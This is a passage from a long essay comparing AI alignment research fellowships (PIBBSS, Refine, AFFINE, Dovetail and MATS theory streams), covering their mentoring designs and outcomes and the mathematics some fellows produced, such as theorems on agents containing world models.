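Soto needed a specialist such as Demski to tell whether an argument about updateless agents was sound, whereas Clarke could check his results by counting, and anyone with the same model and autoencoder can repeat the count. Clarke's background also helped in the way PIBBSS intended, since a biomedical researcher has plenty of practice in telling a real pattern from an accident of the data. The organizers credited him with bringing "valuable methodological rigor".

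Knowing that features occur together does not tell a developer whether sparse autoencoders will ever help to catch a model with dangerous goals. Publishing the result also brought little outside feedback. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, a list of posts connected with the program, shows that the write-up appeared on 20 December 2024 and received 36 points and no comments, compared with two comments for John Wentworth's theorem about markets.

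Interpretability researchers do have many other papers to compare a result with. In 2024, one mentor described some of the cohort's interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). The year before, a longtime alignment researcher had given a fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in the field "before we all die". That is much higher praise, but it is a forecast about a person and would take years to check.

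### More work on present-day models

Sorting the projects by their main method shows roughly how they divide between theory and experiment. A project counts as experimental if the fellow mainly ran tests on AI models or computer simulations, or built a working system. All other AI safety research counts as theoretical, including philosophy, law and strategy.

| Cohort | Theoretical | Experimental | Neither |
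|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The project in neither column is Shaun Raviv's preparation for writing journalism about AI safety. Several others are hard to classify. *PIBBSS Summer Symposium 2023* describes Eleni Angelou's talk as being about experiments with prompts, but the work later became a paper on the methodological problems of studying language models. Jan Bauer's 2024 project on the geometry of how models learn from examples in their prompt could go in either column. If two of the borderline projects from 2024 moved to the theoretical column, the share of experiments would be slightly lower than in 2023.

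The change in subject is clearer. About six of the 18 projects in 2023 were about language models or the training of neural networks, compared with about eight of 12 in 2024. Some of those eight were theoretical. Liokumovich, for instance, worked on the mathematics of singular learning theory, and Euan McLean proposed experiments on whether language models are conscious. In 2022, the organizers classified only two of the 20 fellows as working on experimental or applied machine learning, although their categories don't exactly match the ones used here.

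In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann wrote that she had not been entirely happy with the program's concrete research output after its first two years. She was still optimistic about theory, but thought that theory alone "isn't in a great position to know where to go next" or whether it is making progress. She had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling come to nothing for lack of feedback. She wanted PIBBSS to help theorists turn their ideas into testable predictions about real systems.

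She gave Adam Shai's work as an example. Shai and his colleagues apply computational mechanics, a theory of what a predictor has to keep track of, to language models. In an April 2024 post, they reported finding the structure they were looking for inside trained networks. The post received 437 points and 103 comments, far more than any other post on LessWrong's list.

Ammann wanted roughly 10 to 15% of each cohort to do empirical machine learning, and said she would start to worry above 20%. In 2023 the share was already 39% if every experimental project counts. She probably meant a narrower category that would exclude simulations of social rules. Even so, five of the 18 fellows that year (28%) tested language models or applied new methods to them. A mentor who works on interpretability argued for 10 to 20%, so that theorists would hear about real observations and experimenters would pick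 up ideas.

In June 2024 Ammann left to work on a British government program on AI safety. Lucas Teixeira and Nešić took over, with Teixeira as research director, as she announced in *New Executive Team & Board* (2024). In the same discussion of Kidd's post, Teixeira went further than Ammann and favored immediate feedback from current networks over the traditional path in agent foundations, from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He also regards today's networks as only stand-ins for the more powerful systems people worry about, and thinks researchers make mistakes when they forget this.

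Adam Scholl objected that he could hardly imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as depending on immediate feedback from present-day systems. He accepted that most important new theories had involved evidence of some kind, but often in ways other scientists of the time would not have recognized. Teixeira thought PIBBSS would have admitted all three. He would be surprised if Carnot, who studied heat engines, and Shannon, who studied communication, had not gained from the industrial technology of their day.

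Kidd worried that PIBBSS would become another interpretability program when the field needed somewhere for "weird ideas". Teixeira also didn't want his own taste to decide everything. He said the summer fellowship was meant to take more risks than PIBBSS's separate program for longer-term affiliates, and that mentors made the final decisions on fellows. He saw a case for hosting theory he wouldn't choose himself, especially after MIRI changed direction.

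### The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

The fellowship ran again in 2025, and the organizers announced a separate track for cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people. LessWrong's list has a retrospective for each of the first three cohorts but none for 2025, so there are no published figures to compare with the earlier ones.

The organization has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and kept PIBBSS as the name of the fellowship. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* advertised a London fellowship for summer 2026 and two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto. The postdocs work on the mathematics of interpretability, with mentors from mathematics and AI safety. Unlike a summer fellowship, a two-year post fits the 12 to 24 months that Kidd considers ideal for training people who can connect exploratory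 theory with experiments.

PIBBSS still includes theoretical work. In January 2026 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose proposal three of Wentworth's fellows had simplified in 2022, invited applications to work with her there. That summer, PrincInt also helped run the Iliad Fellowship, a three-month program of individual, mentored research. According to *Announcement Iliad Intensive Iliad Fellowship*, one way to get into the fellowship was to do well in an introductory course, which selected people for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science.

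The first winter cohort, of about 20 researchers, was due to start in Cape Town in November 2026. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026) says applicants don't need a project in mind, because PIBBSS will help them develop one during the interviews. It also offers them a dedicated mentor and does not mention an option to work without one.

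## Refine and AFFINE: programs without assigned mentors

PIBBSS gives most of its fellows a one-to-one mentor, but Refine and AFFINE assigned none. Refine ran once, in 2022, for five people who were supposed to start entirely new research agendas. AFFINE brought thirty people to a Czech chateau for a month in spring 2026 to teach one another about the alignment problem. PIBBSS had let a few fellows work without a mentor because they seemed able to manage alone, but the organizers of Refine and AFFINE thought that learning from a single mentor could make a newcomer less original.

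### A generalist instead of a specialist

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture, a London alignment startup where he led a team on epistemology (here, the study of how research makes progress). He explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Almost every attempt to produce new theorists relied on mentoring by existing ones, and Shimi believed that newcomers absorb a mentor's assumptions about what the problem is. For example, someone who learns the subject from John Wentworth will probably see it as a question about agency and abstraction, while someone who learns it from Evan Hubinger may see it as a question about what training puts inside a neural network. After that, it is hard to start from a different view of the problem.

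Shimi also knew that people without a mentor get almost no feedback, since the Alignment Forum offers newcomers very little and they usually don't know any researchers to ask. His compromise was a "generalist mentor" who can see merits and faults in almost any approach and doesn't steer people toward a particular one. He was the only mentor for the five fellows, and he did not assign them problems.

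The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, paid for the program, which ran from August to October 2022. The fellows were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before the program started, the participants read five posts with different views of alignment, by Andrew Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science and a week on what it implies for alignment. One of the main ideas was the "productive mistake", a proposal that doesn't solve the problem but gives others something to build on.

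The plan for the remaining ten weeks was a repeated cycle. A fellow brought Shimi an idea, and they discussed its assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed, then declared it open or closed. If it was open, the fellow did another round on the questions they had raised. If it was closed, the fellow wrote something about it and started in a new direction. They could close an idea because nobody saw how to improve or extend it, because it was irrelevant or because it could wait. Other programs left judgements of relevance to specialists, but at Refine one generalist made them for everybody.

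### Three blog post days

Refine also had its fellows look for readers. *Refine’s First Blog Post Day* followed a week of readings and exercises on epistemology. The second followed the fellows' first week of work on their own ideas and produced fewer posts. Shimi wrote in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* that even fellows who didn't finish a post had done interesting research or reading while trying. He announced the third on a Monday for that Friday, mainly to push the fellows to seek some feedback. According to *Refine’s Third Blog Post Day/Week*, it produced four posts. The fifth fellow was trying out a research support role and didn't write one.

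The fellows' posts received few comments on the Alignment Forum. *Refine*, a page that Ruby and Bagiński maintain there, lists eight posts. Five have no comments on that forum and the other three have six in total, although LessWrong, which carries the same posts, may have more. The post with the most comments, three, was about a course on machine learning safety. Chin titled another post "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time", so at least one fellow seems to have learned something important about relevance.

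### None out of five

Shimi reported the results that November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two of the five fellows were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as zero out of five against the original target.

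Shimi was happy with much else. The fellows had published about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told him that the fellows now had a deep model of the problem. He mentions in a footnote that some fellows already worked in the field and that some of the feedback was negative. Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and Wentworth had agreed beforehand to look at the work of at least a few fellows and say whether it excited them. Unfortunately, Shimi did not report what each of them thought, though theirs was the only planned assessment by anyone but him.

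Shimi gave three reasons for missing the target. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities where many people already worry about AI, so he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected hard enough for four traits that independent theorists need: wanting to start on alignment at once, tolerating the difficulties of working alone, generating their own ideas, and making mistakes and learning from them. Every fellow still had to improve on at least one. Finally, the program had too few exercises. Most sessions went to two of his favorite topics and to feedback on ideas, when he should have started with a tour of existing research and a determined effort to find holes in people's models of alignment.

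The last reason is awkward for the theory behind Refine. The fellows had no specialist telling them how to see the problem, but they spent much of their time on Shimi's own concepts. His remedy was to teach more of the existing research early on, though he had hoped to protect newcomers from its assumptions. He could reply that learning about many approaches constrains newcomers less than training in one. Still, it is hard to teach people enough to judge relevance without also teaching them somebody's view of what is relevant.

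Someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi later argued online that his measure was too harsh. Even a program that did everything right would rarely produce a genuinely new direction, and its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. On that view, two of the five had arguably succeeded. The sample is also tiny. Suppose a very good program gives each fellow a 20% chance of founding a radically new agenda. The chance that none of five does so is:

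0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Even if each fellow had a 45% chance of success, a cohort of five would score zero about one time in twenty. So the score is weak evidence about whether Refine was a good program, and Shimi's description of what went wrong is more informative.

The same critic thought three months was clearly too short, but said that anyone running a longer program would need to be sure the fellows wouldn't do better elsewhere. Another participant suggested a less demanding measure, asking whether established researchers think the fellows are well on the way to developing promising new directions. This would be fairer to a short program, but it would again leave the judgment to the people whose influence Refine was meant to limit.

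By then Shimi doubted the goal of creating new researchers, which he wrote leaves the hardest question, what concretely has to happen to solve alignment, to the next generation. He did not intend to run a second cohort, because he had a plan for working on that question directly and thought he was worse at field-building than almost anyone he knew who did it. In the comments on *What I Learned Running Refine*, a reader asked whether someone else should fill the gap Refine left. Shimi answered that MATS and PIBBSS now covered most of it, and that the main thing MATS would probably not do was reach people with very different backgrounds.

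### A month of peer teaching

AFFINE's founder, Mateusz Bagiński, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, mentored by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) sought at least $179,520 for AFFINE's seminar, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who came. A private funder provided the money, and the seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026. So many people applied that the organizers added an online wing with live talks on the same dates.

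*AFFINE a retrospective* gives two arguments against matching each newcomer with a mentor. The first is that there are too few truly good mentors for this to scale. The organizers saw a bigger problem in the relationship itself, which "does not encourage the sort of heroic agency" that they want from future visionaries. They thought people would explore more freely without a single mentor guiding them.

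Mentors really are scarce. MATS's organizers had also called mentors' time their scarcest resource, and Soares could give his team only one week in six. AFFINE dealt with the shortage by using many mentors for a limited time each. Its organizers thank 19 mentors, including Abram Demski, Richard Ngo and Kosoy, but the call for applications promised only two full-time on site.

The argument about independence has less evidence behind it. Refine removed the specialist mentors and still produced no radically new agenda. Hubinger learned about a problem from people at MIRI and then worked on it from assumptions about AI that many of them rejected. In the argument's favor, Peter Barnett had to step back after a year with Soares to work out what he himself believed. A mentor can clearly shape how someone sees the problem, but that doesn't mean the person would have had a better idea alone.

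At AFFINE, fellows chose from a list of topics the organizers thought were likely to matter for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They read about a topic, discussed it with fellows and mentors, and then taught it to someone else, usually one-to-one. An app held reading material and let people mark which topics they were willing to explain. Planned talks and workshops filled four days a week, and fellows ran their own sessions on two more.

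Peer teaching spreads existing knowledge efficiently. If one person understands a theorem, and everyone who knows it teaches one new person each round, 32 people know it after five rounds. That is enough for the whole seminar, while a mentor teaching one person at a time would need about thirty sessions. A misunderstanding can spread just as fast unless someone checks the original paper or asks a mentor.

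Before the seminar, Johannes Mayer objected that the proposal contained no model of how people become good at alignment research. While trying to teach it, Mayer had found that people avoid the hard problem by reading and doing mathematics because "at least the path is clear". Mayer knew of only one person, Wentworth, who had seriously tried to teach the skill on a larger scale, and even he seemed to have covered only a fraction of it. Bagiński replied that a month of learning shows people which lines of thought fail and why. He added that AFFINE would also try to teach research skills, though he didn't expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later came to the seminar as a mentor.

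Before agreeing to take part, Ngo objected that the organizers wanted "decent team players", which he thought was a poor way to find amazing scientists. Plex, another organizer, replied that they meant to exclude only people who were recklessly disruptive or so overconfident that they blocked good conversation. Peer teaching needs people who enjoy explaining other people's ideas, which is in some tension with the hope for independent visionaries.

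### Guessing what the organizers wanted

The organizers told the fellows that nobody would judge them on output or on how many concepts they learned, but found that the fellows did not believe them. The fellows tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and do that. One participant recalls a mandatory session halfway through at which the organizers told everyone to stop, because there was far too much focus on producing visible results.

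The suspicion was reasonable, because AFFINE's call for applications had said that, if funding allowed, about ten of the most promising people would continue into a year-long fellowship, chosen partly for how well they collaborated. Fellows who hoped for a place therefore had good reason to try to look promising. At MIRI's workshops, too, the people who taught the newcomers were also deciding whom to hire. When feedback on the work itself is scarce, the organizers' reactions are the best signal available, even if the organizers sincerely want people to ignore those reactions.

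Benson-Tilsen had foreseen part of this. The original plan included showcases at which fellows would present what they had learned, and Benson-Tilsen warned that these could create pressure to "publish or perish". Making them optional would merely lower the standard. Benson-Tilsen suggested letting fellows earn full credit for presenting a basic question they had kept returning to and explaining why the obvious answers didn't satisfy them. Shimi had a similar worry at Refine, so he decided to evaluate people when selecting them and after the program, but not during it.

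AFFINE's organizers eventually told the fellows outright to work on ambitious theory, and not on anything empirical or anything they could make much headway on in a month. The organizers say this worked. Their real aim was to let people think freely without worrying about output, and they believe they achieved it, though they admit they cannot measure it. As a sign, they mention how many whiteboards the fellows filled and refilled instead of reading or writing papers. That is weak evidence, because fellows who have just learned that the organizers value open-ended discussion can fill a whiteboard to please them, much as they might write a paper.

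### What peers can tell one another

Peers are good at checking whether someone understands a topic. A fellow who gets stuck explaining Löb's theorem to them knows at once which step is missing. Peers can also find errors, as Barnett did when he noticed that Jeremy Gillen's model agent never planned to gather evidence. Neither kind of help requires much experience in alignment.

Peers can help test an idea's relevance by attacking it. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that researchers get no outside feedback on the very capable minds they are reasoning about, so they have to construct their own. One way is to try hard to refute a plausible hypothesis instead of waiting to come across its flaws. The organizers want to practise this through "builder-breaker" workshops, which resemble Wentworth's game tree and don't need an expert every time. A peer with a different background can also spot a false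 assumption. For instance, an engineer who trains language models may know that a component in a theory has no counterpart in a real system.

It is much harder for peers to say whether an idea that has survived such attacks is worth a year of work. Suppose three fellows judge this independently and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that the majority is right is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

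So it helps a little to ask all three. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and asking more people makes things worse. Nobody knows which case applies to newcomers judging alignment theory, because there is no record of how their judgements turned out. If the newcomers have spent a month with the same reading list and speakers, they are also not independent judges. By choosing the list, the organizers had already made the largest judgement of relevance before anyone arrived.

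### High ratings and plans for January

A month after the seminar, the fellows gave it average ratings of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from it. The organizers call these numbers "really good, actually" but also say that they don't matter. Refine is a reason to agree, because all five of its fellows would have highly recommended it even though, by its own target, it had failed with every one of them. The survey shows that people enjoyed the month and felt they had learned a lot, but not whether their new models of the problem are better than their old ones.

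AFFINE also helped people the organizers had not planned for. Several fellows worked or wanted to work in governance or public communication, and told the organizers that AFFINE had been much more useful to them than governance events. The organizers at first saw their presence as a slight flaw, but now want to invite such people on purpose.

AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and would still like to start a longer fellowship. Benson-Tilsen had urged funders to pay for the full year because learning to approach the problem probably takes several years with sparse feedback, and much of what people gain in a month could otherwise be wasted. The organizers have discussed working with PIBBSS and planned to study Wentworth's MATS stream and MIRI's workshops. They want to introduce the hard problems at the start, schedule fewer events and leave more time at the whiteboard. They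 also want each fellow to have a particular mentor to contact for open-ended guidance, which would make AFFINE more like the mentored programs it set out to replace.

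## Dovetail and the MATS theory track, 2023 to 2026

In late 2024, Alex Altair began paying a few newcomers to do agent foundations research with him, in a group he named Dovetail. Since then he has offered the kind of individual mentoring that AFFINE now plans. According to Dovetail's website, Altair had taken part in two older programs, as a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar.

### A thousand paid hours

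Altair advertised the first fellowship in September 2024 and described it in his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow came from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a project leader's research for a few months. The Long-Term Future Fund had granted him $60,000. By mid-February he had paid the fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research, at $25 an hour. After the first three months, he extended the fellowship by four more.

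The fellows wrote four explainers, two posts with original results that Altair calls small, and two opinion pieces on ideas they had not yet formalized. They produced no papers. Altair's main explanation is that bringing people up to speed takes about three months, so the fellowship ended roughly when the research could begin. The same thing had happened with a different group at AI Safety Camp.

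Altair compares this with projects at AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS that did lead to papers. Most of those had an empirical core, so people could form a hypothesis, train a small model and write a coherent paper within three months, even if the result surprised them. Others were led by someone with an established body of research, such as a professor who already runs a lab and can hand out a small piece of the work. He also partly blames his own level of skill, because he can think of people who have reached the kind of result he wants in three months.

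Writing the explainers also took time. Altair encourages them because a new fellow has to read the papers anyway, and writing an explanation shows the fellow exactly where their understanding stops. He concedes that the group may have produced fewer results because of this.

### What Altair could pass on

In the same retrospective, Altair lists evidence for and against his ability as a mathematician. One item against is "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result". This is limited evidence, since he was evidently not counting explainers or essays, and three years is not very long in a field with so few accepted results. As evidence for his ability, he lists that he is teaching himself graduate mathematics with some success, and that other researchers keep inviting him to workshops, where he can hold his own in technical conversations. He takes little comfort from having funding and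 willing fellows, since he has seen people repeatedly get both without, in his opinion, using them well.

Still, Altair could not show his fellows from experience which early signs distinguish a direction that will end in a theorem from one that won't, because by his own admission he had not yet taken a direction of his own that far. He could teach them how to read a difficult paper, suggest open problems and introduce them to other researchers.

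Altair also found it hard to follow four technical projects at once, even ones he had assigned. He had let the fellows work on whatever interested them most, so their projects differed, which made it harder for them to collaborate and for him to help each of them. In hindsight, he thinks some would have been equally happy working on a shared problem, and he wishes he had asked them to present their projects to one another after a few weeks. He had turned away some applicants because they were too advanced for him to help.

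### Problems on a list

In 2025 the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, gave Dovetail a grant for a larger group, which Altair leads with Alfred Harwood. That year Dovetail offered fellowships of ten weeks, with extensions to a full year for some fellows. It estimated that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, which leaves four weeks for research. To use that time better, the leaders discussed possible projects with applicants in interviews, then paid them £200 to write a detailed proposal. Successful applicants therefore arrived with a problem that two people in the field had already read about and questioned.

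The example projects in the call varied widely in how well defined they were. One was to extend theorem 10 of an information theory paper to several time steps. Another was "Try to make progress on formalizing the fragility of value", the idea that an AI could ruin the future by getting one small part of human values wrong. The first has a clear end point, but a fellow who chose the second would have to decide what counts as finishing. In its 2026 call, Dovetail offered one-page write-ups of well-defined problems, but warned that in other projects a big part of the work is making the problem mathematical at all.

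### A theorem about world models

Many of the posts in *Our Writings*, Dovetail's list of its publications, concern whether an agent that performs well must contain a model of its world. The best-known answer is the Good Regulator Theorem of 1970, by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this can mean very little, because Conant and Ashby count the regulator's rule for choosing actions as its model, even if the rule picks the same action every time. For example, a device that kept a room at a steady temperature by closing a perfectly insulating shutter in all weathers would count as a model of the weather.

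Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved something much stronger. Their environment has finitely many states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, it arrives in state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), or P for short. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent has to be fairly good at every goal of depth up to n, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only which actions the agent picks for which goals can then work out an estimate P̂ with:

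|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.35, δ is 0.2 and n is 201, the estimate is within about 0.053 of the truth. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The observer gets this information by asking the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch 35% of the time. The observer gives it the goal of either pressing the red button first and then having the hatch open at most k times in the next 20 pulls, or pressing the blue button first and then having it open more than k times. The robot can press only one button first, so its first press shows which bet it chose. If k is 6, blue is the better bet, with a 58% chance of success. If k is 7, red is better, with 60%. If the robot switches from blue to red when k rises from 6 to 7, the observer can conclude that the hatch opens on roughly 30 to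 35% of pulls, without looking inside the robot.

The theorem's bound is loose for rare events. With the same n and δ, the estimated rate of an accident that happens once in 1,000 tries could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5 in 1,000, and developers may care most about such rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also show that nothing similar holds for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. They claim only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

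They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as they learned to handle longer goals.

### What Cifuentes added

The proof assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of the world. Richens and colleagues listed the second assumption as a limitation, and Dovetail suggested in its 2025 call looking for a more plausible set of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) dropped both assumptions and, in a separate result, simplified the goals. Santiago Cifuentes became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025 and dated the paper 4 February 2026.

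Random choice makes the agent harder to read. In the hatch example with k at 6, the better bet succeeds 58% of the time and the worse one 42%. If δ is 0.2, the robot only has to succeed about 47% of the time, and it can manage that while picking the worse bet in 60% of cases. The observer may then put the switch in slightly the wrong place and estimate anything from 25 to 35%. For an agent that can handle goals of depth 2n + 1, Cifuentes proves that:

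|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L ÷ n ) + 2L ÷ 3n + 1 ÷ n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ) )

At depth 201, with P and δ as before, the guaranteed error grows from 0.053 to about 0.083. The result also requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise the agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a fair coin every time and reveal nothing.

More surprisingly, the same bound holds in partly observable worlds, even if the robot is blind and every state looks the same to it. After pressing a button, the robot can act at random. It will eventually wander into the right place and pull the lever 20 times, and since the goal has no time limit, no other behavior gives it a better chance. The only decision that matters is which button to press first, and the robot can get that right only if its choice depends on how often the hatch opens.

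Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that the goals refer to the true states of the world, so the blind robot can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, a robot that always observes the same thing could be optimal and know nothing about the hatch. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best plan. Cifuentes suggests a concrete project: working out which probabilities an observer could recover if the goals were about observations.

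The simpler goals offer only two series of steps to choose between. In the original proof, even "the hatch opens exactly 7 times in 20 pulls" covers 77,520 different orders of events. A simpler goal is "the hatch opens on the next pull, or it stays shut on each of the next m pulls", with a different button for each option. If P is 0.35, a perfect agent prefers the first option when m is 3 (35% against 27%) and the second when m is 2 (35% against 42%). Those two choices place P between 32% and 38%. As the goals get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to log n ÷ n, which is faster than the original 1 ÷ √n, though the new proof covers only agents that don't randomize. The bigger improvement is that each goal is short enough for someone to write down. Cifuentes emphasizes that the agent now has to be good at far fewer goals, but this is a smaller gain because Richens and colleagues had noted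 that their own proof uses only n of them.

A newcomer who starts from a published theorem gets much of what a mentor would otherwise have to supply. The definitions are already there, and each assumption is something to try to remove. Success means reaching the same conclusion from weaker assumptions, and any mathematician can check the proof. The newcomer even has some feedback on relevance in advance, since the original paper left open what happens in partly observable worlds. The blind robot meets the formal definition of the problem, but someone still has to judge whether goals about true states or goals about observations better describe a real AI system.

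Not everyone in the cohort worked this way. The other talks listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* include Léo Cymbalista's introduction to computational mechanics and Winter Cross's "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", whose title suggests another theorem.

### Demski and ARC at MATS in 2026

MATS grew to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and theory is now one of its seven tracks. For the autumn program, which was due to run from 28 September to 4 December, MATS described the track's methods as largely "paper, pen, and proof". The track covers more than agent foundations. One stream is on singular learning theory and is meant for people who don't mind running experiments, and another is about whether AI systems have moral status. MATS expects fellows to finish with a paper, report or formal result, and many to keep refining it after the program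 ends.

Abram Demski's stream is the closest to MIRI's old agenda and studies the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems. Each week, Demski meets each fellow alone for an hour and the whole group for two hours, sometimes with outside collaborators. He starts by discussing his current research and the fellows' interests, and aims to settle on a topic by week 2. That leaves about eight weeks of the ten-week program to work on the topic. Over the full program, each fellow gets perhaps ten hours alone with Demski.

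According to the stream's description, a person's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A good philosopher who knows almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, while a good mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. So Demski wants fellows who can already judge both correctness and relevance to some extent, which makes sense if they will help choose the problem.

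Fellows in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stream, by contrast, join an existing research program aimed at explaining mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. ARC pairs each fellow with a suitable mentor, and the two choose a project based on ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. They meet for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. Fellows work in ARC's offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, so they can get opinions from more than one person.

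MATS also lists a London stream with a similar flavor, on "mechanistic estimation", which means calculating from a system's structure a quantity that people usually estimate by random sampling. A very small case shows the idea. Take one component of a neural network that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and feed it random numbers from a standard bell curve. Averaging 10,000 outputs gives a figure that is typically within 0.006 of the true mean. A short calculation gives the mean directly:

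1 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.399

Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so researchers look for approximations. A fellow who invents one can compare it with a sample and see how far off it is, which is quicker feedback on correctness than most theorists get.

### Kosoy's fellows

Vanessa Kosoy's stream, which began at MATS in the winter of 2022 to 2023, provides a longer record of what fellows produce when the agenda is already mathematical. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, ideal candidates have proved difficult original theorems, have turned vague ideas into rigorous ones, and know the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. Applicants must also solve mathematical problems. Fellows get a weekly hour-long group call, answers to written questions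 within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts.

A large part of the agenda is infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's approach to the problem that an agent is too small to hold a complete description of its world. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is zero and the rest follow no computable pattern. An ordinary Bayesian learner considers only complete descriptions of the sequence, and every one it can compute is false. An infra-Bayesian learner can use the hypothesis that every second digit is zero without specifying the others, and plan for the worst values they could take.

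The fellows usually started from something Kosoy had sketched but not finished. In *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, they tried to repair a logical language she had outlined for describing such hypotheses. They wanted its operations to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the inputs never causes a jump in the output, but "and" was not continuous. For example, if two beliefs both put a ball exactly one meter away, they agree, but if one of them changes the distance even slightly, no position satisfies both. The fellows tried several other mathematical settings and report that "we fail to find something that works". They did get a weaker version to work on finite sets, where it covers all their examples. Their work established that certain approaches fail, but not whether the obstacle is a technicality or something deeper.

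*Infra-Bayesian haggling* expands one of Kosoy's drafts about agents that play a game repeatedly. Each agent acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the highest payoff for it, drops that hypothesis when the other player's moves contradict it, and tries the next best. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents start by defecting in the hope that the other will cooperate, then gradually lower their demands. The post proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a patient enough agent will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis predicts. It only conjectures the more interesting claim that two such agents will usually reach an outcome neither could improve without hurting the other. The post is partly meant for people looking for a problem to work on.

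Another project led to *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024), which starts from the fact that a simple rule can need an enormous machine. To check whether the twentieth symbol from the end of a text is a 1, a machine that reads from left to right has to remember the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Kosoy's agenda needs a measure of complexity closer to the length of the rule. A framework for this already existed, but according to the post version of the paper, it had no good way to limit running time and no natural guarantee against outputs growing exponentially with the input. The project introduced a new kind of machine to fill those gaps. Like Cifuentes, Ali Cataltepe could start from existing definitions and a known defect.

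### Precise problems and who supplies them

| | Starting point | What fellows produced |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, first cohort | Four separate projects within a broad agenda | Four explainers, two small results, two opinion pieces |
| Dovetail, 2025–26 | Proposals agreed beforehand, some based on a published theorem | A paper extending a theorem, and talks that include an introduction to existing work |
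| Kosoy's stream | Sketches and known gaps in a formal theory | A paper, two proved propositions, a partly unsuccessful repair, and an explainer with criticism |

Fellows who started from a precise problem produced more new mathematics, but other differences between the programs could explain this. Kosoy asks for people who have already proved difficult theorems, while Dovetail accepts anyone from a keen undergraduate to a postdoc. Dovetail's second cohort also had more money, two leaders and the experience of the first. The outputs are hard to compare because a good explainer may be more useful to the field than a minor theorem. Demski's and ARC's 2026 MATS streams would make a better comparison, since they have the same length and similar support, and differ mainly in how much of the problem is defined before the fellow arrives.

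These programs also need a source of precise problems. Dovetail took one from Google DeepMind, and Kosoy drew hers from years of work on her own theory. A fellow who fills a gap in someone else's framework gets good feedback on the mathematics but learns less about whether the framework is worth working on.

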